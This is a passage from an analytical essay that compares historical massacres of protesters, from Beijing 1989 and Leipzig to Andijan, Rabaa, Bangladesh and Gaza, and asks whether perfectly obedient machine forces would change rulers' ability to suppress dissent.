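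At the briefing on 18 May, Xu Qinxian told his superiors that the protests were a political problem and that the police could deal with them. If they had to involve the army, he said, it should wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He would not lead armed troops into a city where good and bad people were mixed together. He later told a historian that he would "rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history." The party expelled him, and he spent four years in prison.

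The recording of Xu's trial, which appeared online in late 2025, makes his refusal look less absolute. Xu passed the order on to his army by telephone before he left headquarters. He told the court that the unit should carry it out and that only he was unwilling to take part. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian 2026) explains that his fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind the next day, and that he began issuing instructions. By then Yang Shangkun, who ran the Central Military Commission under Deng, had decided to remove him.

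The 38th Army set off on 20 May without its commander, Xu Qinxian, who had refused to lead it. Two weeks later it led the bloodiest part of the advance. The government lost one general but kept the use of his army, which weakens the hope that human soldiers are a safeguard against massacre.

Others resisted more quietly. Seven senior commanders signed a petition against using the army on the people. On the night of the crackdown, Xu Feng, who commanded a division of the 39th Army, kept most of his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had broken. On the morning of 4 June, the 28th Army reached Muxidi, where residents showed its soldiers the bloodstained shirts of the dead. The air force chief used a loudspeaker on a helicopter to order a counterattack, but the commanders ignored him. Their men walked away, and the crowd burned 74 of their vehicles.

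An article in The National Interest quotes an internal party count of 1,400 soldiers who "shed their weapons and ran away," which is under one percent of the force. The count is second-hand, and some of these men were probably fleeing an angry crowd rather than disobeying orders. The article also describes battles between rival army units, but the military documents that Jacobs and Buckley examined contradict this. It quotes Munro, who thought China may have been closer than most people realise to an army revolt like the one in Romania that December. That is possible, but the known refusals were all passive. Officers stalled, hid or went home, and there is no good evidence that any unit fired on another.

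Some soldiers in Beijing were swayed by the protesters in 1989, but this made no difference to the outcome. Xi Jinping later told officers, incorrectly, that "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy".

### What the other soldiers were for

One army did the worst of the killing in Beijing, but Deng brought in parts of thirteen more. His reasons determine how many of these troops a machine force would have to replace. It would need to do the work of any who were there to get through the crowds and hold the city. If the machines were obedient, they would not need to replace troops who were there in case other soldiers mutinied.

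There is good evidence for the second explanation. Jacobs and Buckley report that Xu's stand frightened party elders into mobilising a huge number of troops. Wu devotes a section of his book to the leadership's precautions against coups and mutinies. Harlan Jencks, the China scholar who wrote the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, thought Deng's reason for bringing units from all over the country was "probably" to prevent any single army or regional commander from dominating the capital. Deng may also have wanted as many senior commanders as possible to be implicated in the killing. Jencks repeated a report that soldiers in the rear had orders to shoot any in front who hesitated, but he was writing five months after the event and nobody has confirmed the report.

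The timing is weak evidence that the force grew because Xu balked. His notes from the meeting on 18 May include a figure of 50,000 troops. If that was the entire plan, the force quadrupled after he balked, but it also grew after residents had stopped the first attempt, which was an equally good reason to send more men. And 50,000 may have been only one region's share, because the army's planners were giving Deng a figure of 180,000 at about the same time. In that case, most of the force was already planned before anyone knew that a general was reluctant.

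The units' actions after they arrived are a better guide to their purpose. Troops held as insurance against a mutiny would normally wait outside the city and watch the others, but most of these units had a route to the square and had to get through barricades to follow it. They came from the west, south, east and north, so residents could not mass on a single road as they might have against one column. The 12th Army, which flew in on 4 June and never entered the city, looks much more like a pure reserve.

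After the square was cleared, the army still had to hold Beijing. Soldiers patrolled the streets while police made arrests. Wu told Cao that workers and residents kept protesting after 4 June, in the capital and elsewhere, and that the authorities responded with a large campaign of investigations and arrests. None of this work was a precaution against the army itself.

Extra columns also protected the government against both the risk that a crowd would block a column and the risk that its commander would lose his nerve. If each of five columns has an even chance of failing to arrive, and the chances are independent, all five will fail on average once in 32 attempts. In practice the chances are not independent, since a single rumour of mutiny can unsettle several columns. Even so, enough columns got through in Beijing, although the 28th Army fell apart and Xu Feng's division hung back.

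Deng could probably have used fewer men if he had trusted all of them, but nothing in the record suggests that a small force would have been enough. With perfectly obedient machines, he would not have needed to guard against mutiny or send as many spare columns. He would still have had to clear the roads, occupy the city and find the organisers.

### Leipzig, 9 October

Four months after the crackdown in Beijing, many people in Leipzig expected the same there, and hospitals prepared for casualties. East Germany's parliament had endorsed the Chinese crackdown. Protesters had been marching on Monday evenings after prayers at the Nikolaikirche, and the police had beaten some of them. On 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to stop the marches, with weapons if necessary.

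On Monday 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, several times as many as the week before. By the usual count, about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, roughly one for every nine marchers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer from Egon Krenz, a senior member of the Politburo. Meanwhile six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, issued an appeal for calm that loudspeakers carried across the city. Hackenberg pulled his men back, and the crowd walked around the ring road and went home.

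The following Monday's march was much larger. On 17 October the Politburo voted to remove the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

The size of the crowd was one of the reasons the regime lost the will to use force. The security forces had prepared to break up a demonstration, but 70,000 people were too many to disperse with truncheons and dogs. They could only shoot or stand aside. No written order to shoot has come to light, and nobody knows whether the men would have obeyed one. Some militiamen had not turned up for duty.

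East Germany also lacked the military backing that Deng had. Soviet tanks had rescued its government from an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Moscow kept its troops in their barracks. Slantchev and Matush doubt that this explains much, and point out that Soviet soldiers did fire on protesters in Lithuania when ordered to. But those killings took place in January 1991 and inside the Soviet Union, so they are weak evidence of what Honecker could have expected from Moscow in October 1989.

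### Why a ruler might choose not to repress

Slantchev and Matush model when a ruler who could repress protest would be better off not doing so. They object to the usual explanations for a night like the one in Leipzig, that the crowd was too big or the troops were unreliable, because both assume a ruler always wants to repress and sometimes cannot.

The model has a ruler and two citizens. Each citizen has a number *t* between 0 and 1 that measures how much they like the regime. A citizen gets *t* if the ruler stays and 1 − *t* if the ruler falls. The ruler moves first and sets a level of repression, *k*, which is the harm a citizen suffers for taking any political action. Supporters who act suffer it too, because the ruler cannot tell them from opponents in advance. Each citizen then opposes the ruler, supports the ruler or stays at home, without knowing what the other will do.

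If nobody opposes the ruler, the ruler stays. If somebody opposes the ruler and nobody defends the ruler, the ruler falls. If one citizen opposes and the other supports the ruler, they fight, and the regime wins with probability *q*. Both citizens suffer a loss of *c* from fighting, and the loser suffers a further penalty, *d*.

When the other citizen is staying at home, it is worth opposing the ruler if 1 − *t* − *k* is greater than *t*, or

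*t* < (1 − *k*)/2.

More repression lowers that limit, so fewer people are hostile enough to act. A supporter has no reason to act at all unless the regime is in danger, because it survives if everybody stays at home. Against a citizen who is certain to oppose, it is worth defending the regime only if

*t* > 1/2 + [(1 − *q*)*d* + *c* + *k*]/(2*q*).

More repression raises this limit, so a supporter has to be more devoted to come out.

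The results can be strange. In an invented example, one citizen dislikes the regime (*t* = 0.2), the other likes it (*t* = 0.8), and everybody knows this. The regime wins 80 percent of fights, with *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2.

| Repression (*k*) | What the citizens do | Chance the ruler survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | opponent acts 15% of the time, supporter 74% | 94% |
| 0.20 | opponent acts 59% of the time, supporter 54% | 67% |
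| 0.50 | opponent acts, supporter stays at home | 0% |
| 0.70 | both stay at home | 100% |

In the first two rows, neither citizen can be sure what the other will do, so each acts only some of the time. Very light repression is nearly safe for the ruler because the opponent expects a fight, and very heavy repression is completely safe. Moderate repression is the most dangerous for the ruler because it is harsh enough to keep the supporter indoors but too mild to stop the opponent.

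A ruler who can repress at 0.70 should do so, and Deng's China fits that row. But if a budget crisis or the loss of an ally cuts the maximum to 0.55, the best policy is almost no repression at all. The ruler then bets that enough supporters will turn out, which is the wager in the title of *The Authoritarian Wager*. A modest loss of capacity can therefore end most repression suddenly, even though the security forces remain loyal. Slantchev and Matush find that the same incentives persist when citizens' preferences are private. Rulers who take the bet tend to be confident of winning a fight, while less confident rulers keep repressing as hard as they can.

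The model deliberately leaves out mutiny and assumes that repression costs the ruler nothing. An automated force would offer something close to these conditions, but obedience alone does not determine whether the ruler would use it. A ruler with perfectly loyal machines would still do best to leave them unused if they could raise repression only to the middle of the table. If the machines raised the maximum from 0.55 to 0.65, however, that small gain in capacity would take this ruler from almost no repression to total repression, because in the example everyone stays at home once *k* passes 0.6.

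The model only partly explains Leipzig. East Germany's ruling party had more than two million members, and they did not come out to defend it. The model predicts this after years of general repression. But it also describes a wager, which requires a decision, and the government seems to have failed to make one. On 9 October a provincial official could not get an answer from Berlin while 70,000 people were walking towards him.

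### Timișoara, December

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania since 1965, was more decisive. In mid-December a crowd gathered in the western city of Timișoara to stop the authorities from evicting László Tőkés, a Hungarian pastor who had criticised the government. The gathering soon became a protest against Ceaușescu. On 17 December Ceaușescu berated his defence minister and the head of the Securitate, the secret police, because their men had gone out without live ammunition. That evening the army and other security forces opened fire and killed dozens of people. The authorities then secretly took some 40 bodies from the city's morgue to Bucharest and burned them.

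For two days this seemed to have worked. But rumours spread that thousands had been killed, and factory workers in the city went on strike. On 20 December they marched into the centre in enormous numbers, soldiers began to mix with them, and the army withdrew to its barracks. Ceaușescu sent trainloads of workers from another region to beat the protesters, but many of these workers refused to fight when they arrived.

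The next day Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the country was behind him, but part of the crowd jeered him on live television. His forces killed about 50 people in the capital that night. On the morning of 22 December the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound, officially a suicide. General Victor Stănculescu took over and ordered the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, soldiers soon detained him, and on 25 December a firing squad executed him and his wife. About 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them in confused shooting after he fled.

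The ruler was willing to kill, and for several days his soldiers were too, but he still lost everything in little more than a week. A defender of the willingness claim can reply that the soldiers stopped being willing, so the claim never had a fair test. But this makes the claim much less useful, because a ruler deciding whether to open fire can't know how long his soldiers will stay willing.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Chinese high command quickly withdrew the troops who had done the shooting from Beijing. The size of Deng's force may also have helped here, because with units from 14 armies the command could send those men away before they had spent weeks among the families of the dead. In Timișoara, the soldiers who had fired on the crowd on Sunday were still facing it on Wednesday. The two countries differed in many other ways, including how much of the population had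 turned against the government, so this can be only part of the explanation.

Of the three cities, Timișoara is where obedient machines might have made the most difference. Unlike the soldiers, they would not have been ashamed by Wednesday, and strikers could not have won them over in the street. But the defection that brought down Ceaușescu took place in an office in Bucharest, when General Stănculescu ordered the army back to barracks. An automated force would also have had someone in his position, who could have given the same order.

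## Killings that ended protests and killings that did not, 2005 to 2025

On 13 May 2005 troops in Andijan, a city in eastern Uzbekistan, shot dead several hundred people during and after a mass protest. The protest was over by nightfall, and Uzbekistan had no protest on that scale for the next seventeen years. President Islam Karimov stayed in office until he died in 2016. Few recent cases fit the willingness claim so well. Forces in Ukraine, Bangladesh and Nepal have also shot protesters since then, but the governments there lost power within days or weeks.

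### Andijan: the jailbreak and the square

The trouble began with the trial of 23 local businessmen, whom the government accused of belonging to an Islamist group. Their bakeries, workshops and building firms employed thousands of people in a poor region and paid better than most. Relatives and workers stood outside the court every day, and by 10 May they numbered between 700 and 1,000, according to *Bullets Were Falling Like Rain* (2005), a Human Rights Watch investigation based on more than fifty interviews.

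Around midnight on 12 May, after officers started arresting supporters of the accused, between 50 and 100 men attacked a police building and an army barracks and carried off assault rifles and grenades. They then rammed the prison gate with a vehicle. Prosecutors later said that 527 of the 734 prisoners had been freed, including the businessmen. The attackers lost an hour-long gun battle outside the headquarters of the National Security Service, the secret police, but they easily took the regional government building, which had one guard. By the government's count, four policemen, two soldiers and three prison guards died in the raids.

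So the government faced an armed revolt as well as a protest, which makes Andijan a less clear-cut case than Beijing. The gunmen telephoned supporters and asked them to come to the square outside the building, and thousands of others followed, nearly all unarmed. OSCE/ODIHR (2006), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, put the crowd at 10,000 to 15,000 by late afternoon. People queued at a microphone to complain about unemployment, corruption and unfair trials. Many had brought their children, and many stayed because of a rumour that Karimov was coming to hear them.

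Troops first fired on the square at about six in the morning. The UN human rights office's *Report of the Mission to Kyrgyzstan* (2006), which drew on interviews with refugees, says that soldiers then drove up in an armoured vehicle and a truck every hour or two until the afternoon and shot into the crowd. Human Rights Watch thought these attacks had probably killed well over a dozen people, and possibly as many as fifty. Protesters lay down, carried off the wounded, then stood up and went on with the speeches. They also seized at least twenty policemen and officials, whom the gunmen held inside the government building.

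The crowd kept growing while this went on. One man who stayed, a furniture maker, said that people felt safe together, but "if you are alone, one or two, the government would deal with you." Fifty deaths in a crowd of 10,000 come to 1 in 200 over a whole day, which supports his view. Others told ODIHR they were afraid of being shot on the way home. Simple models of safety in numbers leave out the possibility that leaving is more dangerous than staying once troops hold the surrounding streets.

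One of the gunmen's leaders spent part of the day negotiating by phone with the interior minister, Zokirjon Almatov. Witnesses said Almatov offered a way out to Kyrgyzstan but refused to send anyone to listen to the crowd. By about four o'clock troops had blocked most of the streets. Shortly after five they opened fire on the square from several sides, without warning.

The crowd fled up Cholpon Prospect, the only road where nobody seemed to be shooting. The gunmen put their hostages in front, hoping that soldiers would not fire on officials. Some 300 people at the head of the crowd came to a school where armoured vehicles blocked the way. Soldiers shot at them from behind sandbags and from the roofs, and almost all of them died, as did most of the hostages. Many people in the much larger group behind them also died. A few gunmen in the crowd shot back. Two wounded survivors said that soldiers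 went along the road the next morning killing people who were still alive. About 500 people walked all night to Kyrgyzstan, and troops shot at them again near the border.

ODIHR estimated that 300 to 500 people died, which is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 of the crowd. That is close to the rate at Amritsar on the official count, and in both places people could not get away. The worst of the killing took place on Cholpon Prospect, among people who had already left the square, so it did not help clear the square. Sandbags and marksmen on roofs suggest a planned ambush, though they would also fit a plan to catch escaping gunmen. In 2020 Uzbekistan's deputy prosecutor general, Svetlana Artykova, admitted that troops had shot civilians. She blamed bad communication and misunderstood orders, according to Fergana's *20 Years Since the Tragic Events in Andijan* (2025).

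### How many died, and how many soldiers came

The government first gave a toll of 173 and later raised it to 187. It classed 60 of the dead as civilians and blamed the gunmen for all of them, as OSCE's *ODIHR Director Link renews call for international investigation* (2015) recalls. Independent estimates are much higher:

- OHCHR received a report of some 400 bodies near the school alone, and heard that morgue staff had to forge death records.
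- A law enforcement officer who helped load the bodies onto trucks thought there were about 500.
- Fergana gives 500 to 1,500 as the range of human rights groups' estimates.

All of these figures come from witness accounts. ODIHR could not get visas for Uzbekistan, and nearly all the refugees it interviewed had fled along Cholpon Prospect, where the killing was worst. They knew little about people who fled in other directions. ODIHR's estimate of 300 to 500 deaths is the most careful, but a journalist who visited sixteen cemeteries found only 61 graves from that day, and nobody has shown where the other bodies went.

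Nobody has published a count of the troops, and the government never said which units did the shooting. The best clue is the sanctions list in the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2007/338/CFSP* (2007), which names the men European governments held responsible. They include commanders from an army brigade, the Defence Ministry's special forces, and two Interior Ministry units, one rapid-reaction and one special forces. Several witnesses told OHCHR that many of the soldiers did not look local to the region, and supposed that local men would have refused to shoot.

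Witnesses described trucks carrying 30 or 40 soldiers, in columns of a few vehicles. The number who fired may therefore have been in the hundreds, but that is a guess based on what frightened people could see. Police and soldiers also manned roadblocks up to five kilometres from the centre. The evidence is too thin to say whether a small force defeated a large crowd in Andijan or several thousand men sealed the city while a few hundred shot.

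### Silencing the city

The government did a great deal of work in Andijan after the shooting stopped. Fire engines washed the blood off the streets, and workers painted over bullet marks. Soldiers surrounded a hospital. Officers took journalists' memory cards and gave them thirty minutes to leave. Ten days later, a Human Rights Watch researcher driving to the city passed through six checkpoints in an hour. The authorities hired students to patrol the streets, and informers from the neighbourhood committees (mahallas) watched for strangers visiting bereaved families. OSCE (2005) reported that the organisation's media representative, Miklos Haraszti, saw signs of "an information blockade".

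From June, the police detained hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, and beat many of them until they signed confessions or named others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burying the Truth* (2005). State television showed people begging Karimov for forgiveness. Officials went from house to house to find out who was missing, and pressed families to bring their relatives back from Kyrgyzstan.

Fifteen men went on trial in the Supreme Court in September. All pleaded guilty, in statements that ODIHR's observers thought sounded rehearsed. Of 103 witnesses, 102 gave the official version. The other, Mahbuba Zokirova, said troops had deliberately shot people who were running away, and the judge interrupted her. The defendants received sentences of between 14 and 20 years. Lower courts tried more people behind closed doors, and by mid-December they had sentenced at least 25.

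The shooting on 13 May lasted one day and hit whoever was on the road, while the selective repression took months and needed people who knew the neighbourhoods. If both caused the later quiet, the number of men who fired on Cholpon Prospect is a poor guide to the size of the force Karimov needed.

Foreign governments did not punish him much. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2005/792/CFSP* (2005) banned sales of arms and riot equipment and barred twelve officials from entering the EU, but the EU had lifted these sanctions by the end of 2009.

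The next comparable protests came in July 2022, in the autonomous region of Karakalpakstan, over a plan to remove its constitutional right to secede. They were the country's biggest since 2005, according to openDemocracy's *A guide to the violent unrest in Uzbekistan's Karakalpakstan region*. Security forces fired explosives that went off among the protesters, and 21 people died. The authorities later prosecuted 61 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Karakalpakstan Victims Await Justice Three Years On* (2025). But Karimov's successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, dropped the plan within days, according to DW's *Karakalpakstan protests* (2022).

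The massacre certainly ended the Andijan protest and probably frightened people far beyond the city, but its contribution to the seventeen quiet years that followed is impossible to measure. Large protests were almost unheard of in Uzbekistan before 2005 as well. Karimov had banned nearly all opposition and imprisoned thousands of devout Muslims, so the country would probably have been quiet for much of the time after 2005 even without the massacre.

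### Rabaa, 2013

Egypt's security forces killed more people in one day than the Uzbek troops had. In July 2013 the army under General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed Mohamed Morsi, an elected president from the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's main Islamist movement. Morsi's supporters camped in Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square for more than six weeks. Security forces killed dozens of them nearby on 8 July and again on 27 July, but the camp remained. Human Rights Watch estimated from a satellite image that 85,000 people were there on the night of 2 August. The interior minister said there were more than 20,000 on the camp's final day.

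On 14 August police and soldiers attacked with armoured vehicles, bulldozers and snipers. Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014) counts at least 817 dead and puts the true figure at probably above 1,000. Egypt's Health Ministry counted about 600 dead protesters. Kenneth Roth, the director of Human Rights Watch, told Rath (2014) that the operation took about twelve hours and that almost none of the promised warnings and safe exits materialised. Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 of the people present died, depending on the figures used.

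According to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2014), the government's plan for the Rabaa operation anticipated several thousand deaths, more than occurred. There is rarely such direct evidence that a government considered mass killing beforehand and accepted it. The rulers' intentions at Timișoara and Jaleh Square can be disputed, but there is little doubt about the government's intentions at Rabaa.

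Protesters did not rebuild the camp. At least 173 more people died in clashes over the next three days, according to HuffPost's *Security Forces Used Excessive Lethal Force*. The government imposed a state of emergency and a night curfew. Police arrested the Brotherhood's leaders and thousands of its members, and the government declared it a terrorist organisation. Smaller marches continued for about a year while attacks by armed militants increased. Sisi became president in June 2014 and still rules Egypt.

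Egypt had also shot protesters in 2011, but failed to end the protests. An official inquiry found that at least 846 people died in the eighteen days before President Hosni Mubarak fell, about as many as at Rabaa. The police did most of the killing, and the army held back. War on the Rocks' *Would the U.S. Military Repress Protesters?* attributes the army's restraint partly to concern for its reputation and partly to soldiers who identified with the crowd. Some junior officers threw down their rifles and joined the protest.

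The crowd in 2013 supported the Muslim Brotherhood, which many soldiers regarded as an enemy. Millions of Egyptians had marched against Morsi in June. Within two and a half years, the same army protected one crowd in Cairo and helped to massacre another. Soldiers' willingness to kill therefore depends on whom they are facing, and a ruler with machines would not have to rely on it.

### Kyiv, Dhaka and Kathmandu

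Protests began in Ukraine in November 2013, when President Viktor Yanukovych backed out of an agreement with the European Union. On 30 November riot police beat a few hundred students in Kyiv's main square, the Maidan, and the next day hundreds of thousands of people protested. Protesters occupied the square all winter. About a hundred protesters and more than a dozen police officers died, most of them between 18 and 20 February 2014.

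On the morning of the 20th, gunfire killed nearly fifty protesters in and around a single street. Ukrainian prosecutors blamed most of these deaths on one company of the Berkut riot police, about two dozen men. If they are right, Yanukovych had a small force willing to shoot protesters, which is what a ruler needs according to the small-force claim. That evening parliament voted to send the security forces back to their bases, with the help of deputies from his own party. The police guarding the government district left the following afternoon, and Yanukovych fled Kyiv that night. The army had played almost no part. Yanukovych had replaced its chief on the 19th and sent for paratroopers, but they did not reach the square in time to affect the outcome.

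Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, had many more people killed and held out for longer. In July 2024 students were protesting against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for the descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. On 16 July police shot Abu Sayed, an unarmed student standing with his arms spread, and video of the shooting spread across the country. The government cut off the internet and sent the army to enforce a curfew. On 21 July the Supreme Court abolished most of the quota, but by then the students were angry about the deaths and soon demanded that Hasina resign. UN investigators estimated in 2025 that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

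On 4 August about ninety people died, and the students called on the whole country to march on Dhaka the next day. That night the army chief told Hasina that his soldiers would not be able to enforce the curfew, Reuters later reported. He and his generals had already decided that the troops would not fire on civilians. Hasina flew to India on 5 August as crowds closed in on her residence.

Nepal's government fell fastest and after the fewest deaths. On 8 September 2025 thousands of young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu to protest against corruption and a ban on social media. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban overnight. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned in the afternoon. The army took control of the streets that night. More than seventy people died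 in all, including some in the fires.

A defender of the willingness claim can fairly set Nepal aside, because Oli had no time to order more killing and we don't know whether it would have worked. Bangladesh is harder to dismiss, because Hasina's forces killed for three weeks, on a larger scale than at Rabaa, and a bigger crowd came out with each pause.

### Tanzania and Myanmar

President Samia Suluhu Hassan of Tanzania stood for re-election on 29 October 2025 without her two main challengers. One, Tundu Lissu, was in prison on a treason charge, and the electoral authorities had disqualified the other. Protests broke out on polling day in Dar es Salaam, Mwanza, Arusha and other towns. Police fired on the protesters, soldiers joined the police on the streets, and the government shut down the internet for about five days. Officials announced that Hassan had won almost 98 percent of the vote,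 and she took the oath on 3 November at a ceremony closed to the public.

The death toll is very uncertain. The UN human rights office spoke of hundreds of deaths, and the main opposition party, Chadema, claimed more than 1,000. Prosecutors charged hundreds of people with treason. When activists called for new protests on 9 December, police and soldiers patrolled the main towns and almost nobody came out. As at Andijan, arrests and patrols helped keep people off the streets afterwards, as did memories of the shooting.

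Myanmar's army arrested the elected government on 1 February 2021. Millions of people marched, and doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank clerks went on strike. The security forces killed few people in the first weeks but far more from the end of February. On 27 March they killed more than 100 people in about forty towns. By mid-April a Burmese monitoring group had counted more than 700 dead.

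The killings stopped the huge marches, and protest in the cities shrank to small groups that gathered for a few minutes and scattered. But thousands of young people left for the borderlands, where ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades trained and armed them. In September the opposition's shadow government declared war on the army. Tens of thousands of people have died since. Individual soldiers deserted, as in Syria in 2011, but no large unit changed sides. The generals kept the capital and the biggest cities but lost control of much of the country.

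### What best separates the outcomes

In all seven cases, enforcers shot dead unarmed people in numbers that shocked the country, but some governments survived and others fell. The cases were chosen for this contrast, which makes them useful for disproving an explanation, since one clear exception is enough. They can't be used to estimate a ruler's odds of survival, because the selection itself determined how many of the governments survived.

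| Case | Deaths | Outcome within a month | Outcome to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andijan, 2005 | 187 official, 300–500 by the most careful estimate | protest over, city sealed | no comparable protest until 2022 |
| Rabaa, 2013 | about 600 official, 817 to over 1,000 by independent count | camp gone, Brotherhood leaders in prison | Sisi in power |
| Kyiv, 2014 | about 100 protesters | president fled | Yanukovych in exile; Russia seized Crimea and later invaded |
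| Myanmar, 2021 | over 700 by mid-April | protest and killing both growing | civil war |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | up to 1,400 | prime minister fled | Hasina in exile, sentenced to death in her absence |
| Nepal, 2025 | 19 on the first day, over 70 in all | prime minister resigned | government replaced |
| Tanzania, 2025 | disputed, probably hundreds | protest over, president sworn in | renewed protest failed in December 2025 |

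The death toll is a poor guide to whether killings ended a protest. Governments fell after 19 deaths in Nepal and many hundreds in Bangladesh, while others killed hundreds and survived. Adjusting for crowd size helps a little. At Andijan and Rabaa, security forces killed at least one in every hundred people present, while in Bangladesh the dead were a tiny fraction of those who marched. But the deaths in Tanzania were also spread over several cities, and protest still stopped.

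Geography better explains which killings ended protests. At Andijan the government faced protests in one city, and at Rabaa it faced mainly one large camp, although there were protests elsewhere in Egypt. In Bangladesh, Nepal and Myanmar people rose in dozens of towns, and in Ukraine protesters had taken over regional government buildings across the west while others still held the Maidan in Kyiv. A government can concentrate its best troops on one place, as Hafez al-Assad did in Hama. Tanzania is again the exception, though the protests there lasted only a few days and were smaller than those in Bangladesh.

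A news blackout is the easiest explanation to reject. It seems to have helped the government in Andijan, where people in the rest of the country saw only state television, and perhaps in Tanzania. But Hasina's government fell despite cutting off the internet for days, and Myanmar's generals cut it off night after night and still faced resistance. The Rabaa killings happened in the middle of Cairo with cameras running. In Nepal, the ban on social media helped to start the protest. Blackouts may still make it harder for witnesses to find each other afterwards, but none of these cases tests that properly.

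The army's loyalty best accounts for which governments survived. The army stood by the rulers of Uzbekistan, Egypt, Tanzania and Myanmar, who all kept power, while the governments of Ukraine, Bangladesh and Nepal fell after the army stayed out or refused to continue. Loyalty does not explain why Myanmar ended in war while in Tanzania the protests stopped. That difference is better explained by what protesters could do next. The Burmese had a deposed government to rally around, weeks of strikes behind them, and armed allies at the border, and the Tanzanians had none of these.

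An army may abandon a ruler because he is already losing, which makes it hard to tell whether its decision affected the outcome. Bangladesh offers the best evidence that the decision mattered in itself, because the generals made it before Hasina fled, while she was still trying to enforce the curfew. In Nepal the government collapsed so quickly that the army hardly had a decision to make. With four explanations and seven cases, one explanation was also quite likely to fit well by chance.

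Still, the pattern counts against the simplest form of the willingness claim. Yanukovych, Hasina and Oli all had enforcers who would kill, but they lacked a large reserve that would carry on after the first units had fired and the crowd had come back bigger. The two dozen men in Kyiv could not hold the capital by themselves once parliament and the rest of the police had given up. To help Yanukovych much, a machine force would have had to replace the paratroopers as well as the men who fired.

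Hasina's fall is the better case for the view that machines would have changed the result. Obedient machines could have kept shooting on 5 August, when the soldiers would not. Nobody knows whether that would have stopped a march on Dhaka from all over the country or only made it bloodier. More protest followed each of the earlier killings, but those were all far smaller than what a force with no reluctance to shoot could have carried out.

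### The Gaza fence, 2018–19

The protests at the fence between Gaza and Israel should be considered separately from the others because the state that shot at the protesters did not govern them in the ordinary sense. From 30 March 2018, Palestinians gathered near the fence every Friday to demand an end to Israel's blockade and the right of refugees to return. The largest crowds were in the tens of thousands. Israeli soldiers faced them from behind earth banks on the other side. Israel's military chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said he had deployed more than 100 marksmen for the first day.

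A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2019 that 189 Palestinians died during the demonstrations between 30 March and the end of December 2018. Israeli forces shot dead 183 of them and wounded another 6,106 people with live ammunition. Thirty-five of the dead were children. Sixty people died on 14 May, the worst day. Soldiers often aimed at the legs, so more than thirty people were wounded for every one killed.

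Israel's rules of engagement let soldiers shoot people they identified as leading or inciting a riot, which in principle is selective violence. Israel said it fired only as a last resort against people trying to breach the fence, and that Hamas, the Islamist movement governing Gaza, was using the crowds as cover for attacks. Israel's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the rules in May 2018. The commission found that most of the shootings it examined were unlawful, and that soldiers had also shot medics, journalists and people standing far from the fence. Staying well back and doing nothing did not guarantee safety, so people had less reason to hold back than they would have had if the violence had been truly selective.

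The risk was high by the standards of most protests. About 150 people were wounded each week. In a crowd of 10,000, an illustrative figure, each person would have had roughly a 1 in 65 chance of being shot on any given Friday. Yet the protests continued almost every week for 21 months. The crowds shrank, and the organisers suspended the weekly marches at the end of December 2019, during a period of indirect understandings between Israel and Hamas. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to fear, exhaustion, or disappointment that so little had changed.

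The marksmen succeeded by a narrower measure, because the crowds never broke through the fence in large numbers, although small groups cut through it at times. But the shooting did not stop people from coming to the fence.

Israel's position in Gaza differed from that of a ruler facing citizens, in ways that both hindered and helped it. Hamas backed the protests, and Israeli police could not go from house to house the next morning, as Uzbek police did in Andijan and as an ordinary government can. But Israel did not depend on the protesters' work or taxes, so they could not threaten it with a strike. Nor could they win over its soldiers, who were across a fence and belonged to the opposing side in a long conflict.

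Gaza is the closest of these cases to an automated force, because the shooters were out of reach and almost certain to obey. Israeli forces also flew small remotely piloted drones over the crowd to drop tear gas. The gas could scatter people for a few minutes, but they usually returned the following Friday.

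## What research found about killing and dissent

Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to measure how dissent responds to repression across many cases, and they have often disagreed about whether repression increases or reduces it. The best-developed answer is that violence increases opposition until the violence reaches a certain level, and then crushes it. Most of the evidence for this comes from civil wars, and the most detailed evidence comes from a war in which the government had a great many soldiers.

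### The inverted U

Ted Gurr, in *Why Men Rebel* (1970), and several other writers of the period proposed that dissent rises and then falls as repression becomes harsher. Moderate repression gives people a grievance and leaves them free to act on it. Severe repression adds to the grievance but makes acting on it too dangerous or breaks up the groups people would have acted through.

*Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov, 2022) lists studies of this idea going back to 1968. They dealt mainly with protest and other resistance short of war, and most of the tests used national figures and indirect measures of coercion. A yearly score for how repressive a country is can't show whether a particular shooting increased or reduced protest the next day.

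The inverted U is also hard to disprove. If protest grows after a massacre, as it did in Bangladesh in 2024, a supporter of the idea can say the government had not yet killed enough people, and if protest stops, that it had killed enough. Testing the idea requires a rough estimate of where the peak lies, which takes much more detailed data than a national score.

### When staying at home stops being safe

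By the 1980s some researchers were paying more attention to who suffered the violence. Mason and Krane (1989), in *The Political Economy of Death Squads*, modelled the choices ordinary people make when death squads are killing suspected opponents. While the squads choose their victims carefully, anyone who keeps out of politics is safe, so active support for the opposition may fall, at least for a time. As the killing spreads and becomes more indiscriminate, keeping out of politics no longer keeps people safe, and some turn to the rebels for protection, including people who would rather have avoided both sides.

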